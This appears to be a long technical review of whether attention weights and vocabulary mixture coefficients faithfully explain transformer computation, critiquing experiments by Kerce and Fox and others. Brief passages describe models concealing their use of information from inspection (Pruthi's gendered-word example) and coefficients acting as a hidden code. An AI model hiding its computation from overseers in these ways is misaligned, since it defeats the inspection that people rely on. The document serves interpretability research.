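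Another approach applies the constraint just before the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that breaks its final hidden state into a weighted sum of known concepts, a weighted sum of unknown concepts and a residual. Each word's score is then the sum of their contributions, and each concept has its own embedding, much like a word in a vocabulary. This makes the final step easier to account for than in the dual-stream design, where the feed-forward contribution is an unlabeled vector. But a transformer still computes how active each concept is, and the breakdown doesn't show that computation. Measuring an unknown concept's contribution also doesn't reveal what the concept means.

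### Which objections to attention remain

The frozen stream is most effective against the objection that a position's vector contains content from other words. In this design, a weight on "fell" is a weight on the word itself, at least for the content that the head copies, so a reader can trace that content without following it back through earlier layers.

Kobayashi and colleagues' objection about vector length is easier to handle but still applies. In the worked example, "saw" has a coefficient of 0.2 in head 1 and a slice of length 3, so its contribution has length 0.6. "The" has a larger coefficient, but its contribution has length 0.3.

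Attention sinks rely on a short value vector at the first token. Identity mixing removes the matrix that could shorten that vector, so the embedding itself would have to be short. But rescaling the slices, as in the dual-stream version, makes their lengths similar apart from a learned adjustment. Without a short vector, the head has to write something even when no word is relevant, and a reader could mistake the result for a meaningful choice.

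Different attention weights can still produce the same output. A slice in the late-fusion model has 64 entries, so by Brunner and colleagues' argument, a head's weights at the 500th token could change in at least 435 independent directions without affecting its output. Some of these changes would not matter to a reader. For example, if the token stream contains no position information, swapping the weights of 0.1 and 0.2 on the two occurrences of "the" changes neither the output nor the coefficients. Other changes would give a different mixture of words with the same output.

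Nearly identical embeddings cause a similar problem. Lazić and colleagues proved that, under common training conditions, the output vectors of tokens absent from the training data move closer together, and so do their embeddings in models that use the same vectors for input and output. They found this collapse among the 99 unused tokens in Google's Gemma 3 models. If a head mixed two of these tokens, a reader would see two distinct names with precise shares, even though swapping one token for the other would barely change the model's later computation.

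Deliberate concealment, like the hidden use of gendered words in Pruthi and colleagues' models, would be harder than in an ordinary transformer but still possible in principle. With a frozen token stream, a neighboring word can't pass on "Ms." as content. But attention can still bring "Ms." into that word's context stream and change its key, which changes how much attention later positions give the word. Inspecting every head at every position would reveal the weight on "Ms." at the neighboring word, but inspecting only the final position might show only slightly different weights on neutral words.

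## Do vocabulary mixture coefficients mean what they appear to say?

Vocabulary mixture coefficients accurately record a state only if the model used them to build it. In Kerce and Fox's frozen design, each head's output meets this condition because its coefficients are sums of attention weights. If someone fits coefficients to a finished state, many different sets usually fit equally well. Even exact coefficients can mislead, since a model may not use most of the words in a mixture, or may use small differences between coefficients to carry information that none of the words express.

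### Two mixtures, one state

Suppose a vocabulary has four items whose embeddings are the corners of a square: "hot" (0, 0), "wet" (2, 0), "cold" (2, 2) and "dry" (0, 2). The center of the square is half of either diagonal pair:

0.5 × "hot" + 0.5 × "cold" = (1, 1)

0.5 × "wet" + 0.5 × "dry" = (1, 1)

Someone who found the first mixture would think the model was undecided about temperature, while someone who found the second would think it was undecided about moisture. A quarter of each word also gives (1, 1), and nothing in that vector shows which mixture produced it.

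The center isn't a special case. Here are two mixtures that both equal (1, 0.5):

| | hot | wet | cold | dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mixture | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second mixture | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The two mixtures disagree even about which word has the largest share.

The cause is the same as for attention weights. With V vocabulary items and states of d numbers, the coefficients can change in at least V − d − 1 independent directions without affecting the state. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, has states of 5,120 numbers and a vocabulary of about 150,000, so it has roughly 145,000 such directions.

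Requiring the coefficients to be non-negative helps in some cases. Without this rule, a fit always succeeds if the embeddings span the whole space, so success is not evidence of anything. The rule limits solutions to states in the convex hull, the shape whose corners are the embeddings. On the boundary of the square the solution is unique, so (1, 0) has to be half "hot" and half "wet", but states inside the square still have more than one solution. Many internal states may not be in the hull. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* compared last-layer states with token embeddings and found that they occupy clearly different regions, so a fit to such a state would probably leave an error.

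Another option is to choose the mixture with the fewest words. This doesn't help at the center of the square, where the two diagonals tie, but it can work better in higher dimensions. If two different mixtures of k words gave the same state, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k embeddings that equals zero. So if no 2k embeddings are linearly dependent, at most one mixture of k words fits.

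Real embeddings probably satisfy this condition only narrowly. The same paper found that a few directions dominate the embedding tables of several models, which makes the embeddings of many groups of words nearly linearly dependent. A tiny error in the state could therefore change which words the fit selects. Even if there is a unique shortest mixture, the model might have used a different one. If a head averaged all four corner words equally, a search for the fewest words would wrongly return one of the two diagonal pairs.

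### Reading states and weights as words

Researchers interpreted models' internal states in terms of vocabulary words before they built models around word mixtures. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced one such method, the logit lens, in 2020. It works fairly well near the output, but in the middle layers its top words often look like noise. The usual explanation is that each layer uses its own rotated coordinates.

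The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) learns a correction for each layer. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) compared it with the logit lens on a small 12-layer model. In the middle layers, decoding accuracy was about 5% to 8% with the logit lens and 30% to 36% with the tuned lens. Given "It was the best of times, it was the", the model predicted "worst". The logit lens showed relevant words only in the last three layers. The tuned lens showed "worst" about six layers earlier and "opposite" soon afterward, which looks like a step toward finding the antonym of "best".

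A tuned lens is a second trained model, so the words it produces may partly reflect what the lens learned. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) therefore avoids fitted tools and works directly from the original model's weights and activations.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, interpreted a model's weights as words, which requires no input text. After GPT-2 was trained further on movie reviews, the changes in its weights corresponded to words that express opinions about movies. The researchers also used the vocabulary to transfer a trained classifier's weights into a model that had never learned the task. In 30% of cases, the resulting model was 70% accurate on IMDb reviews without more training. So the vocabulary captures some real information about the weights, although most of the transfers were less accurate.

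Dar and colleagues also traded exactness for readability by using the transpose of the embedding table, which is only an approximate inverse. Converting a vector into word scores and back without loss requires an exact inverse. But a person can read only the top of a list of 50,000 scores, and with an exact inverse the top entries represented the vector poorly. The transpose gave more representative top entries.

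Backpack language models avoid the fitting problem, since they compute their weights first and then build the final state from them.

Many components have no clear meaning when read as a mixture of vocabulary words. In *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026), a language model labeled the list of top words for each of 1,152 feed-forward channels. It classed 45% of the lists as word pieces and found nothing recognizable in another 36%. The lists also cover only what a channel writes, so to learn what activated two of the channels, the researchers had to run the model containing them on 10 million tokens. One channel responded to words from microbiology and biochemistry, and the other to the first pieces of long words.

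In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin estimates that a unit's output vector alone narrows the word to about a seventh of the vocabulary, or some 7,000 items in a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's. The vector can't identify the word by itself because a unit's contribution depends about equally on its weights and on when it is active. About three quarters of what activates a unit has no name in the vocabulary.

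Oskin also found that a readability score can be higher when training fails. He trained the same model eight times, and three of the runs went badly. On a measure of how well a unit's weights identify the inputs that drive it, the five successful models scored between 33.6 and 38.4, and the three failures scored between 40.7 and 49.2. The model with the worst predictions had the highest score, probably because its early layers had kept less variety, which left less to identify.

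### Reasoning with mixed words

Since 2025, researchers have also had models reason with word mixtures. Normally, a model writes out its reasoning by choosing one token at a time and using that token's embedding as the next input. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces the chosen token with a mixture. If the model gives "let" a probability of 0.6 and "I" a probability of 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "let" plus 0.4 times that of "I". Before mixing, the method drops unlikely tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities. It needs no training, and the model still writes its final answer in ordinary tokens.

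These coefficients are exact and need no fitting, because the model's next input is built from them. Zhang and colleagues argue that a mixture lets the model explore several lines of reasoning at once, and describe the results as highly readable. On four math and science tests, QwQ-32B's average accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.3%, with 11.6% fewer tokens.

However, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* that the model's next prediction depends mostly on the top word in the mixture. They collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B and compared its next prediction after the full mixture, the top word alone, and the second word alone. The full mixture gave almost the same prediction as the top word, while the second word usually gave a completely different one.

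The top word often has nearly all the weight, so Wu and colleagues also built mixtures with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 at points where the two words led to different continuations. According to the logit lens, the model followed both words for the first two or three layers, and then the first dominated. The lens is unreliable in early layers, but the comparison of predictions doesn't depend on it. Reading 0.4 as the second word's share of the reasoning would greatly overestimate its influence.

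Wu and colleagues didn't reproduce the gains in accuracy either, although they used Zhang and colleagues' code. Zhang and colleagues had reported that Soft Thinking raised QwQ-32B's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 76.9% to 83.3%. Wu and colleagues measured 76.7% with Soft Thinking and 77.9% with ordinary reasoning. Averaged over eight benchmarks, Soft Thinking scored 2.3 to 6.4 percentage points lower than ordinary reasoning in all three models.

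*The Illusion of Superposition* supports the finding about the top word. Replacing a mixture with its top word barely changed QwQ-32B's internal states. The states before and after the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. This is weak evidence by itself, because the mixtures had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats, about the same as two words with weights of 96% and 4%. When the mixtures contained several candidates, these were often punctuation marks or prepositions, and a mixture of "(" and "{", for example, hardly represents two lines of reasoning.

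A separate experiment avoids this problem by using equal weights. In Pythia-1B, the uncertainty in the mixture collapsed in the final layers, but it stayed high in an untrained copy. The collapse developed gradually during training, which suggests that models learn to narrow the mixture to one word because they are trained to predict a single next token.

Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, tested whether vocabulary mixtures can replace written reasoning. They replaced the text of a model's reasoning with the mixtures and measured how far its predictions for the last tokens returned to normal. Across five models and 23 tasks, Soft Thinking's mixtures restored the predictions only slightly, and mixtures from a different question did about as well. CODI and SIM-CoT, two methods that train the model to reason this way, restored most of the effect of the written reasoning.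 But those methods build on hidden states, so their success doesn't show that vocabulary mixtures are faithful.

The best evidence for mixtures comes from a method that trains the model to use them. In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, Deng and colleagues compress each segment of written reasoning into one state, convert that state into word probabilities, and mix the word embeddings in those proportions. This mixture replaces the original state, so its coefficients describe the new vector exactly but the old one only approximately. The model then learns to produce such mixtures itself.

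On the MATH-500 benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 79.8%, compared with 73.8% for one trained on written reasoning, while using about a quarter as many tokens. With raw hidden states in place of mixtures, it scored 67.8%. Keeping the states close to the vocabulary therefore seems to improve accuracy.

For each of a set of arithmetic problems, the researchers also wrote several alternative solutions and measured how strongly the mixtures supported each one. On average, the support was spread over three or four solutions, so words from several solutions had sizable coefficients, which is uncommon in Soft Thinking's mixtures. But alternative solutions often share numbers and steps, and the measure doesn't test whether removing one solution's words would change the answer.

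Such a test matters because a convincing reading can describe states that the model doesn't need. Coconut, a 2024 method, feeds a model's last hidden state back in as its next input. Its developers used the logit lens to argue that these states explore several branches of a logic puzzle in parallel. *The Illusion of Superposition* removed the states from four models fine-tuned with this method, and accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. The models were finding the answer directly from the question. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) also reports that disturbing Coconut's states has little effect, and that they end up far from the vocabulary's embeddings. But in a two-layer model trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzle, removing the states reduced accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

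### Information that no word names

A correctly named coefficient can also carry information that its name doesn't cover. Researchers who study concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, call this problem leakage. These models first score a list of human-chosen concepts, such as the color of a bird's wing, and then predict the answer from those scores alone. In principle, a person can check the concepts and see exactly what the answer was based on.

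Suppose one of the concepts is whether a handwritten digit is a 4. A 9 looks a little like a 4 and gets a score of 0.08, while a 0 gets 0.01. A person would correctly read both scores as "not a 4". But the next part of the model can tell the two digits apart by checking whether the score is above 0.05, even though none of the concepts is whether the digit is a 9 or a 0. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2021 by using concepts for only two digits and finding that the scores still helped a model tell odd digits from even ones in general.

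One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1, which removes the difference between 0.08 and 0.01 but can reduce accuracy if the chosen concepts don't cover everything the task requires. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed adding a separate channel for the missing information, and predicting the concepts one after another so that each can depend on the earlier ones. The separate channel resembles the context stream in Kerce and Fox's models. It carries the unnamed information separately, but doesn't make it readable.

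Mixture coefficients have the same weakness, as in the earlier example where the size of the coefficient for "bank" signaled which kind of bank was meant. Rounding the coefficients would limit this but not rule it out. Even if each of 36 heads had to choose one of two words, a single position would have about 69 billion possible patterns, which a model could use as a code. A more informative test is to replace a word's different coefficients with their average. If the output changes, the model was using the differences.

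Some developers want their models to carry information that words don't name. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which trains models to reason with word mixtures, keeps every state inside the convex hull of the embeddings but warns that some points there are less interpretable than others. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) replaces the vocabulary with 12,000 to 24,000 learned vectors. This reduces the computation per step, and the paper lists as an advantage that the states are no longer limited to the meanings of words. The coefficients would still be exact, but they would apply to learned vectors instead of words that a person could look up.

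### Constraining what a head detects

In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) tried to make attention readable by forcing each head's output to decode to words. He reports that each head learned to promote common words in fixed proportions whatever the text was, because this was the easiest way to reduce the prediction error. The outputs were easy to read but contained no information about the text. Kerce and Fox's frozen heads can't fail in quite the same way, since they can copy only words that occur in the text.

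Oskin instead constrained what a head detects and left its output free. He passed every entry of the value vector through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range 0 to 1. An entry can then act as a detector, with 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". A second version combines pairs of detectors. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.8, "A and B" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and "A but not B" is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

He counted a channel as readable if its value varied between contexts and was within 0.1 of either 0 or 1 more than half the time. By this definition, 44% to 62% of value channels were readable in models with 125 million parameters, which mostly predicted text about as well as a conventional model. One channel responded to words such as "businesses" and "taxes", and another to "body", "mind" and "love". But only about half of the readable channels he sampled had one clear meaning, so a person can't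 always say what a readable channel detects.

Pushing the values toward 0 or 1 was also risky. Oskin used a penalty of v(1 − v), which is zero at both ends, so a dead unit that is always 0 gets the same zero penalty as a detector that is 1 in half of all contexts and 0 in the rest. In one model, the penalty left only 2% of feed-forward channels readable. Adding a second penalty for channels that vary too little raised this to 25%. Letting each unit learn how far to act as a logical operator instead of a conventional one raised the feed-forward figure to 78%, with 50% of attention channels readable.

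These percentages are somewhat fragile. Most channels vary only slightly more than the cutoff requires, so the percentages can swing by tens of points during training. Each result also comes from a single training run.

The logit lens matched the outputs of only 38.7% of the feed-forward units to a recognizable category of words. Counting units matched by either the logit lens or a tuned lens raised this to 65.3%. The remaining third may represent concepts the vocabulary has no word for.

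The design seems to make some explanations shorter. When the model continued "The cat is much bigger" with "than", about 15 components accounted for the prediction, compared with about 1,200 in a conventional model. Part of that gap may come from the counting method. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin shows that components often cancel each other out, and that counting only their net effect reduces the number for a conventional model from thousands to dozens. Even with this design, some predictions still involved hundreds of components.

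The editing results are more impressive. Oskin changed individual units so that they promoted a chosen word, adjusted the edits to be equally strong, and measured how much they disturbed predictions where the unit was inactive. Edits to conventional units caused 1.4 times as much disturbance as edits to the new ones in the first three layers, 184 times as much in layers seven to nine, and 52 times as much in the last three. Across all positions, including those where the unit was active, the total change was only about 1.4 times as large with conventional units, so the new units' main advantage was confining the change to positions where the unit was active.

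He could also write a logical condition into a single unit. After he set one input to detect "king" and the other to detect "France", the unit responded only when both were present.

Edits stayed local because the units were active rarely and decisively. Units whose output decoded to a recognizable word tended to be slightly worse places to edit.

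## What have experiments on constrained models shown?

Experiments on constrained models suggest that the constraints make predictions only modestly worse, at least in very small models. They don't show that a person can verify a model's reasoning by inspecting its attention weights or vocabulary mixtures. Kerce and Fox ran most of the experiments, using models with 13 to 29 million parameters, and never tested whether readers draw correct conclusions from either. Their main evidence that the late-fusion design keeps different functions separate is a change in attention weights, not in the model's answers.

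### What the constraints cost

Kerce and Fox measured how much the constraints worsened prediction using validation loss, the prediction error on text the model hasn't trained on. The dual-stream models learned from grade-school teaching materials, and the late-fusion models from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by AI. The last column of the table converts the increase in loss into perplexity, which grows exponentially with loss.

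| Training text | Model | Loss | Increase in loss | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching materials | Two streams, dense mixing | 2.42 | | |
| Teaching materials | Kronecker attention | 2.48 | 2.5% | 6% |
| Teaching materials | Independent attention | 2.50 | 3.3% | 8% |
| Teaching materials | Independent attention and feed-forward | 2.62 | 7.9% | 22% |
| TinyStories | Standard transformer | 1.811 | | |
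| TinyStories | Frozen token stream, dense mixing | 1.840 | 1.6% | 3% |
| TinyStories | Late fusion (independent attention) | 1.906 | 5.2% | 10% |
| TinyStories | Independent attention and feed-forward | 2.102 | 16% | 34% |

In both sets of models, restricting the feed-forward network hurt performance more than restricting attention. This is a problem for anyone who wants to read the whole computation, because attention weights don't describe the feed-forward network.

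The 2.5% figure for Kronecker mixing excludes the effect of splitting the stream, because the dense model in that comparison also has two streams. In a separate test by Kerce and Fox, splitting the stream raised the loss by about 3%, so the total increase over an ordinary transformer is probably closer to 6% for Kronecker mixing and 11% for full independence. The late-fusion comparison uses an ordinary transformer as its baseline, but the constrained models there are also smaller. The late-fusion model has 18.5 million parameters and the standard one has 22.2 million, so some of the 5.2% may be due to size.

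Kerce and Fox report one score per design and don't estimate how much it would vary between training runs. A six-head model with Kronecker attention scored 2.48 in one of their experiments and 2.84 in another with almost the same settings. This unexplained gap is larger than the difference between the highest and lowest scores in the mixing comparison.

Kerce and Fox also varied the number of heads per layer from 4 to 16 while keeping the vectors the same size. The loss fell slightly, from 2.86 to 2.80, and a measure of how much the heads' average attention patterns differ rose from 0.42 to 0.85. They call this specialization. But heads that attend to different positions don't necessarily have functions that a person could name, and the 16-head model has four times as many heads to inspect.

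### Finding the head that resolves a pronoun

Kerce and Fox tested whether individual attention heads connect pronouns to the words they refer to. Their test set has 29 cases from 13 short prompts, such as "Sarah and Tom went to the park. She played." For each of the 36 heads, they counted how often its largest attention weight from the pronoun was on the correct word.

The best head in the late-fusion model succeeded 48.3% of the time, and the best head in the standard model 46.9%. No whole number of successes out of 29 gives 46.9%. Both percentages fit 145 measurements, which would mean 70 successes for the late-fusion head and 68 for the standard one. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* reports the same 48.3% for a head in the same position, but compares it with 25% to 30% for heads in a dense model, which makes the advantage look much larger.

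The constraints seem to have affected the location of the most successful heads more than the best head's success rate. The late-fusion model's top five heads are all in the fourth and fifth layers, while the standard model's best two are in the second and fourth. The late-fusion model also has 12 heads that succeed over 30% of the time, compared with 7 in the standard model.

Kerce and Fox count this concentration as an advantage, but they found the best head by testing all 36, which takes no longer in a standard model. They also don't report whether the best head would be in the same place if the model were retrained. They point out that the standard model's heads in the same five positions were right only 9% of the time on average, but that comparison means little because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer.

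These percentages don't show whether the heads affected the model's answers. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, found two heads in the first layer with equally focused attention. Disabling one had a larger effect than disabling any other head in the model, while disabling the second had almost none.

### Does attention follow meaning or word order?

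Kerce and Fox base their claim that late-fusion heads respond to meaning on a test that swaps two nouns, as in the sentences about Tim, the box and the key. They call a head stable if it favors the same noun in both orders. On average, 42% of heads were stable in the late-fusion model and 19% in the standard model.

These averages come from three sentence pairs, and the percentages are based on a varying number of heads rather than all 36. The late-fusion model's best result was 6 stable heads out of 12, while the standard model's single stable head was 25% in one pair but 12.5% in another. The counts show a clearer advantage for late fusion, which had three to six stable heads per pair while the standard model had one. Still, three pairs are too few to tell whether a head has learned what tools are for or is simply biased toward the word "key".

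The standard model also did better on the "key" example than Kerce and Fox's description suggests. They write that it lacks such specialization, yet one of its heads gave "key" a weight of 0.226 in one order and 0.324 in the other. The late-fusion head gave "key" more weight in both orders, but that weight changed by about the same amount between them.

### Disabling the heads that track position

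The intervention experiment was supposed to show that the late-fusion model handles position and meaning separately. Kerce and Fox scored each head by how much its average weight on the correct noun changed when the noun moved. They labeled heads that scored above 0.075 "recency heads" and disabled them. If other heads handle meaning, the model should still prefer a tool to a container as the thing someone "used". They measured this preference on 58 prompts as the attention weight on the tool minus the weight on the container.

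| Model | Heads disabled | Preference before | Preference after | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | 7 | 0.0058 | 0.0008 | −0.158 |
| Standard | 3 | not stated | not stated | −0.298 |
| Independent attention and feed-forward | 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0068 | −0.672 |

Cohen's d is the change in the average score divided by the spread of the scores. It was −0.158 for the late-fusion model and −0.672 for the most constrained model. The abstract describes the second figure as the result "in baselines", although it doesn't come from an ordinary transformer. The difference between the late-fusion model and the standard model is much smaller.

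The effect sizes also don't measure what share of the preference disappeared. The late-fusion model lost 86% of its preference, and the most constrained model lost 66%. The late-fusion model has the smaller effect size partly because its initial preference was tiny and partly because its scores varied more, with a spread of about 0.032 compared with 0.020 in the most constrained model (both inferred from the table). Kerce and Fox say the most constrained model failed to learn meaning, yet before the intervention its preference for tools was more than three times as strong as the late-fusion model's.

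Another problem is that the preference score probably counts a disabled head's own weights as zero. The late-fusion head with the highest position score is in the last layer, so disabling it can't change the attention of any other head, yet disabling it alone raised the preference score by 0.00215. If the score does count those weights as zero, at least part of the measured effect comes from dropping heads out of an average and doesn't show how the rest of the model responds.

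The heads don't divide neatly into position heads and meaning heads either. The late-fusion model's best head for pronouns has a position score of 0.23, three times the cutoff, so it was one of the seven "recency heads" that the researchers disabled. Three of the six heads they list as stable under a change of word order were also among those seven. The two labels are compatible, because a head can prefer the key in both orders and still give it more weight when it comes last, but they don't identify separate mechanisms for position and meaning.

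These results also undercut Kerce and Fox's advice to use their most constrained design in safety-critical systems. The late-fusion study uses that design, a frozen token stream with independent attention and an independent feed-forward network, as its example of too much constraint. The design had the highest loss, no stable heads in two of the three sentence pairs, and the largest effect size when its recency heads were disabled. At the other extreme, the study reports, without giving figures, that freezing the token stream without restricting attention produced no specialization.

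### Sharpened attention

If a model mainly uses the word with the largest attention weight, a reader could safely ignore the exact sizes of the other weights. Kerce and Fox tested this in trained models by multiplying every attention score by a constant before softmax. In the example with "cup", "fell" and "it", a factor of 4 changes the weights from 0.576, 0.284 and 0.140 to 0.941, 0.056 and 0.003. A factor of 16 raises the weight on "cup" to more than 0.9999.

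| Model | Loss, factor 1 | Loss, factor 4 | Loss, factor 16 | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense mixing | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.16 | 20% |
| Kronecker attention | 1.84 | 2.00 | 2.14 | 16% |
| Independent attention | 1.87 | 2.12 | 2.38 | 27% |

No model collapsed, and Kerce and Fox take this as evidence that the models learned discrete algorithms, which select individual tokens instead of blending several. They attribute the higher loss to overconfidence and say that the models still choose relevant words. They don't report testing this explanation, for example by softening the output probabilities to see whether the loss falls.

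The result is weak evidence for discrete algorithms. Perplexity rose by 35% to 67%, so the models clearly did use the smaller weights. It is also unclear how high the loss would be if performance collapsed, because children's text is often predictable from the last word or two, and the token stream supplies the current word no matter what attention does. To interpret a loss of 2.38, we'd need the loss of the same model with attention switched off or directed at random tokens, which the paper doesn't report.

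The experiment also doesn't show that the constraints caused the robustness. All the models, including the dense one, had a frozen token stream, so Kerce and Fox never sharpened an ordinary transformer for comparison. Of the three models they tested, the one with independent attention degraded most, although its heads are the easiest to read.

They suggest that Kronecker mixing did best because its heads can compensate for one another's errors, which is plausible but untested. If it's true, the model is harder to verify by inspecting its attention weights, since a head's large weight on the wrong word might not affect the answer.

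### Removing a stream

Another experiment comes closer to measuring how much the unreadable part of a model matters. Kerce and Fox removed one stream at a time from a trained model with Kronecker attention. The loss rose from 2.85 to 3.89 (36%) without the token stream, but only to 3.12 (9.5%) without the context stream. They conclude that the token stream carries the essential information and the context stream refines it.

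This model was in token-factor mode, so the first removal took out the original words and everything that attention had moved, while the second took out only what the feed-forward network had written. The small effect of the second removal is encouraging for readability, but a 0.27 increase in loss is a 31% increase in perplexity, and an average over all tokens could hide individual predictions that depend entirely on the feed-forward network. The result doesn't apply to the frozen design, because its context stream also contains the output of attention.

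When Kerce and Fox removed the token stream, the loss rose by 36%. When they replaced it with the embeddings of random words, the loss rose by 28%. They misread this as random words doing more damage than removal, and infer that the model relies on specific learned structure. The right words clearly matter, because replacing them with random ones raised the loss a lot. But some of the damage from removing the stream probably comes from leaving the later steps with an input unlike anything they saw in training.

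### When other parts of the model compensate

Disabling a head can make it seem less important than it is if other parts of the model compensate, as later heads did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer, but this only partly compensated for the change.

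Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. In their experiments, the amount made up varied widely from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

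Some of this compensation, perhaps 30%, happens without any other component reacting. Before the output layer, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If the stream has a length of 5 and a head supplies 1 of that in the same direction as the rest, removing the head leaves 4, which the model scales back up, so the prediction stays the same. Rushing and Nanda also found that replacing a head's output with zeros can change the scaling a lot, and can raise the score of a word that the head supported.

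Compensation may be a bigger problem in larger models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examined induction heads, which help models predict repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and attending to whatever followed it. Disabling the five heads with the clearest induction pattern removed up to 63.7% of the benefit from repetition in some models, but only 4.7% in GPT-2 Medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 Large. Someone reading the attention weights of the two larger models would correctly identify what these heads do but greatly overestimate how much they contribute to predicting repeated text.

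### Training every layer to predict

In *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, Kerce (2026) tried to reduce compensation through training. Ordinary training scores only the last layer's prediction. Per-layer supervision scores every layer's prediction of the next token, with a small weight that grows from about 0.02 for the first layer to 0.08 for the fifth, compared with 1 for the last. Requiring each layer to make progress by itself is meant to make backup mechanisms less likely to develop. The control model had the same architecture, including a frozen token stream, but ordinary training.

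Kerce then disabled pairs of heads in the last layer and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. "Entity heads" track names and things, and "anchor heads" attend to grammatical markers. The Winograd cases are sentences where resolving a pronoun requires knowledge of the world.

| Task | Heads disabled | Test cases | With per-layer supervision | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
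| Capitalization | Entity | 8 | −11.4% | −2.1% |
| Gender of a pronoun | Anchor | 16 | −2.0% | −0.3% |
| Winograd | Entity | 50 | +1.15% | +0.05% |

Kerce summarizes these results as effects "5 to 23 times larger" than in the control. The 23 comes from the Winograd cases, where the supervised model's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.38% to 3.12% and the control's also includes zero. Both effects may be zero, so their ratio isn't informative. The capitalization result is based on only eight cases. A heat map in the same paper gives −2.7% and −0.7% for what appears to be the same test, which would make the effect about four times as large instead of five.

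The spread of the Winograd results is better evidence. Individual changes had a standard deviation of 6.32% in the supervised model and 0.63% in the control, so disabling the heads noticeably affected some predictions in the first model but had almost no effect in the second. However, the changes went in both directions, and the paper doesn't show that the attention weights could be used to predict which cases would be affected.

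Kerce also argues that supervision gives each task its own heads. Disabling the entity heads barely affected gender in the supervised model (−0.2%), but it lowered the probability of the correct answer by 3.3% in the control. Kerce interprets the 3.3% drop as a sign that the control's functions are entangled. That drop is also larger than any effect on gender in the supervised model, so disabling heads did sometimes cause visible damage in the control.

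Steering also worked more smoothly. As Kerce scaled the entity heads' attention from zero to 1.5 times its normal strength, capitalization increased steadily, over a range about four times as wide as in the control. This would help check a reading of the weights, because scaling a head that matters would clearly change the output. Kerce cautions that the redundancy may also make models more robust, so removing it could weaken that robustness.

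In the supervised model, 26% of predictions had settled by the first two layers, compared with 5% in the control. This difference is limited as evidence of readability because it partly follows from how the supervised model was trained. The test applies the output layer to earlier states, much like the logit lens, and only the supervised model's earlier states were trained for that.

Per-layer supervision may make interventions more informative, but these models lack the exact coefficients of the strictest frozen design because, according to the appendix, their values come from both streams and pass through learned matrices. No experiment has yet shown both more informative interventions and exact coefficients in one model.

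*Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers* (Kerce, 2026), a follow-up study, separates the effects of separate streams and per-layer supervision more cleanly. It compared models with both, either or neither, at the same vocabulary and number of parameters. Kerce measured roughly how many independent directions in an intermediate state noticeably affect the predicted words. If there are few, pushing a state toward one word tends to raise the probability of unintended words too. Standard models had about 8 such directions out of 516. Separating the streams added as many as 22, and supervision helped less. This supports the two-stream design as a basis for editing a model, but reliable editing does not establish that a state has been read correctly.

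### Replication and scale

Nobody appears to have replicated these experiments independently or run them on a large model. In the closest larger test, *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with up to 1.6 billion parameters and two streams, one that predicts the next token and one that stores information for later predictions. At the largest size, the model matched a standard transformer's loss with 2.6 times less training text, and across their experiments the design scored 2 to 3 percentage points higher on other tasks on average. Splitting the residual stream therefore doesn't have to make a model worse. But neither stream is restricted to word embeddings, so the study can't show how much performance a model of that size would lose under Kerce and Fox's constraints.

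Kerce and Fox call their late-fusion results a proof of concept and say that the constraints may reduce performance more in larger models, which might depend more on distributed computation. The teaching materials they used for training probably also make readable structure easier to learn than web text would. Kerce adds that larger models may compensate in ways that per-layer supervision can't prevent.

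The tasks, like the models, were limited. Kerce and Fox didn't test multi-step reasoning, which they acknowledge may need the interactions between position and meaning that their design tries to prevent.

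## Can a model's reasoning be proved correct instead of inspected?

Researchers can prove narrow claims about a model's computation, but so far only for small models or for models they have modified to make a proof possible. The most ambitious of these proofs covers a GPT-2-sized model's choice between a single and a double closing quotation mark on 1,280 listed prompts. A weaker method measures how often an unmodified model agrees with a symbolic program, which can provide good evidence but not a proof.

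### Turning a model into code

People could analyze a model with existing tools if it were an ordinary computer program. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers under constraints that let them convert the finished model into Python. Each component reads a few named variables, such as a token or its position, and writes its result to a new variable, so results never mix. Each attention head selects a single position instead of averaging over several. Because every variable has a limited set of possible values, a feed-forward network can be converted into a lookup table. The models were trained to sort lists, recognize balanced brackets and classify short texts, among other tasks.

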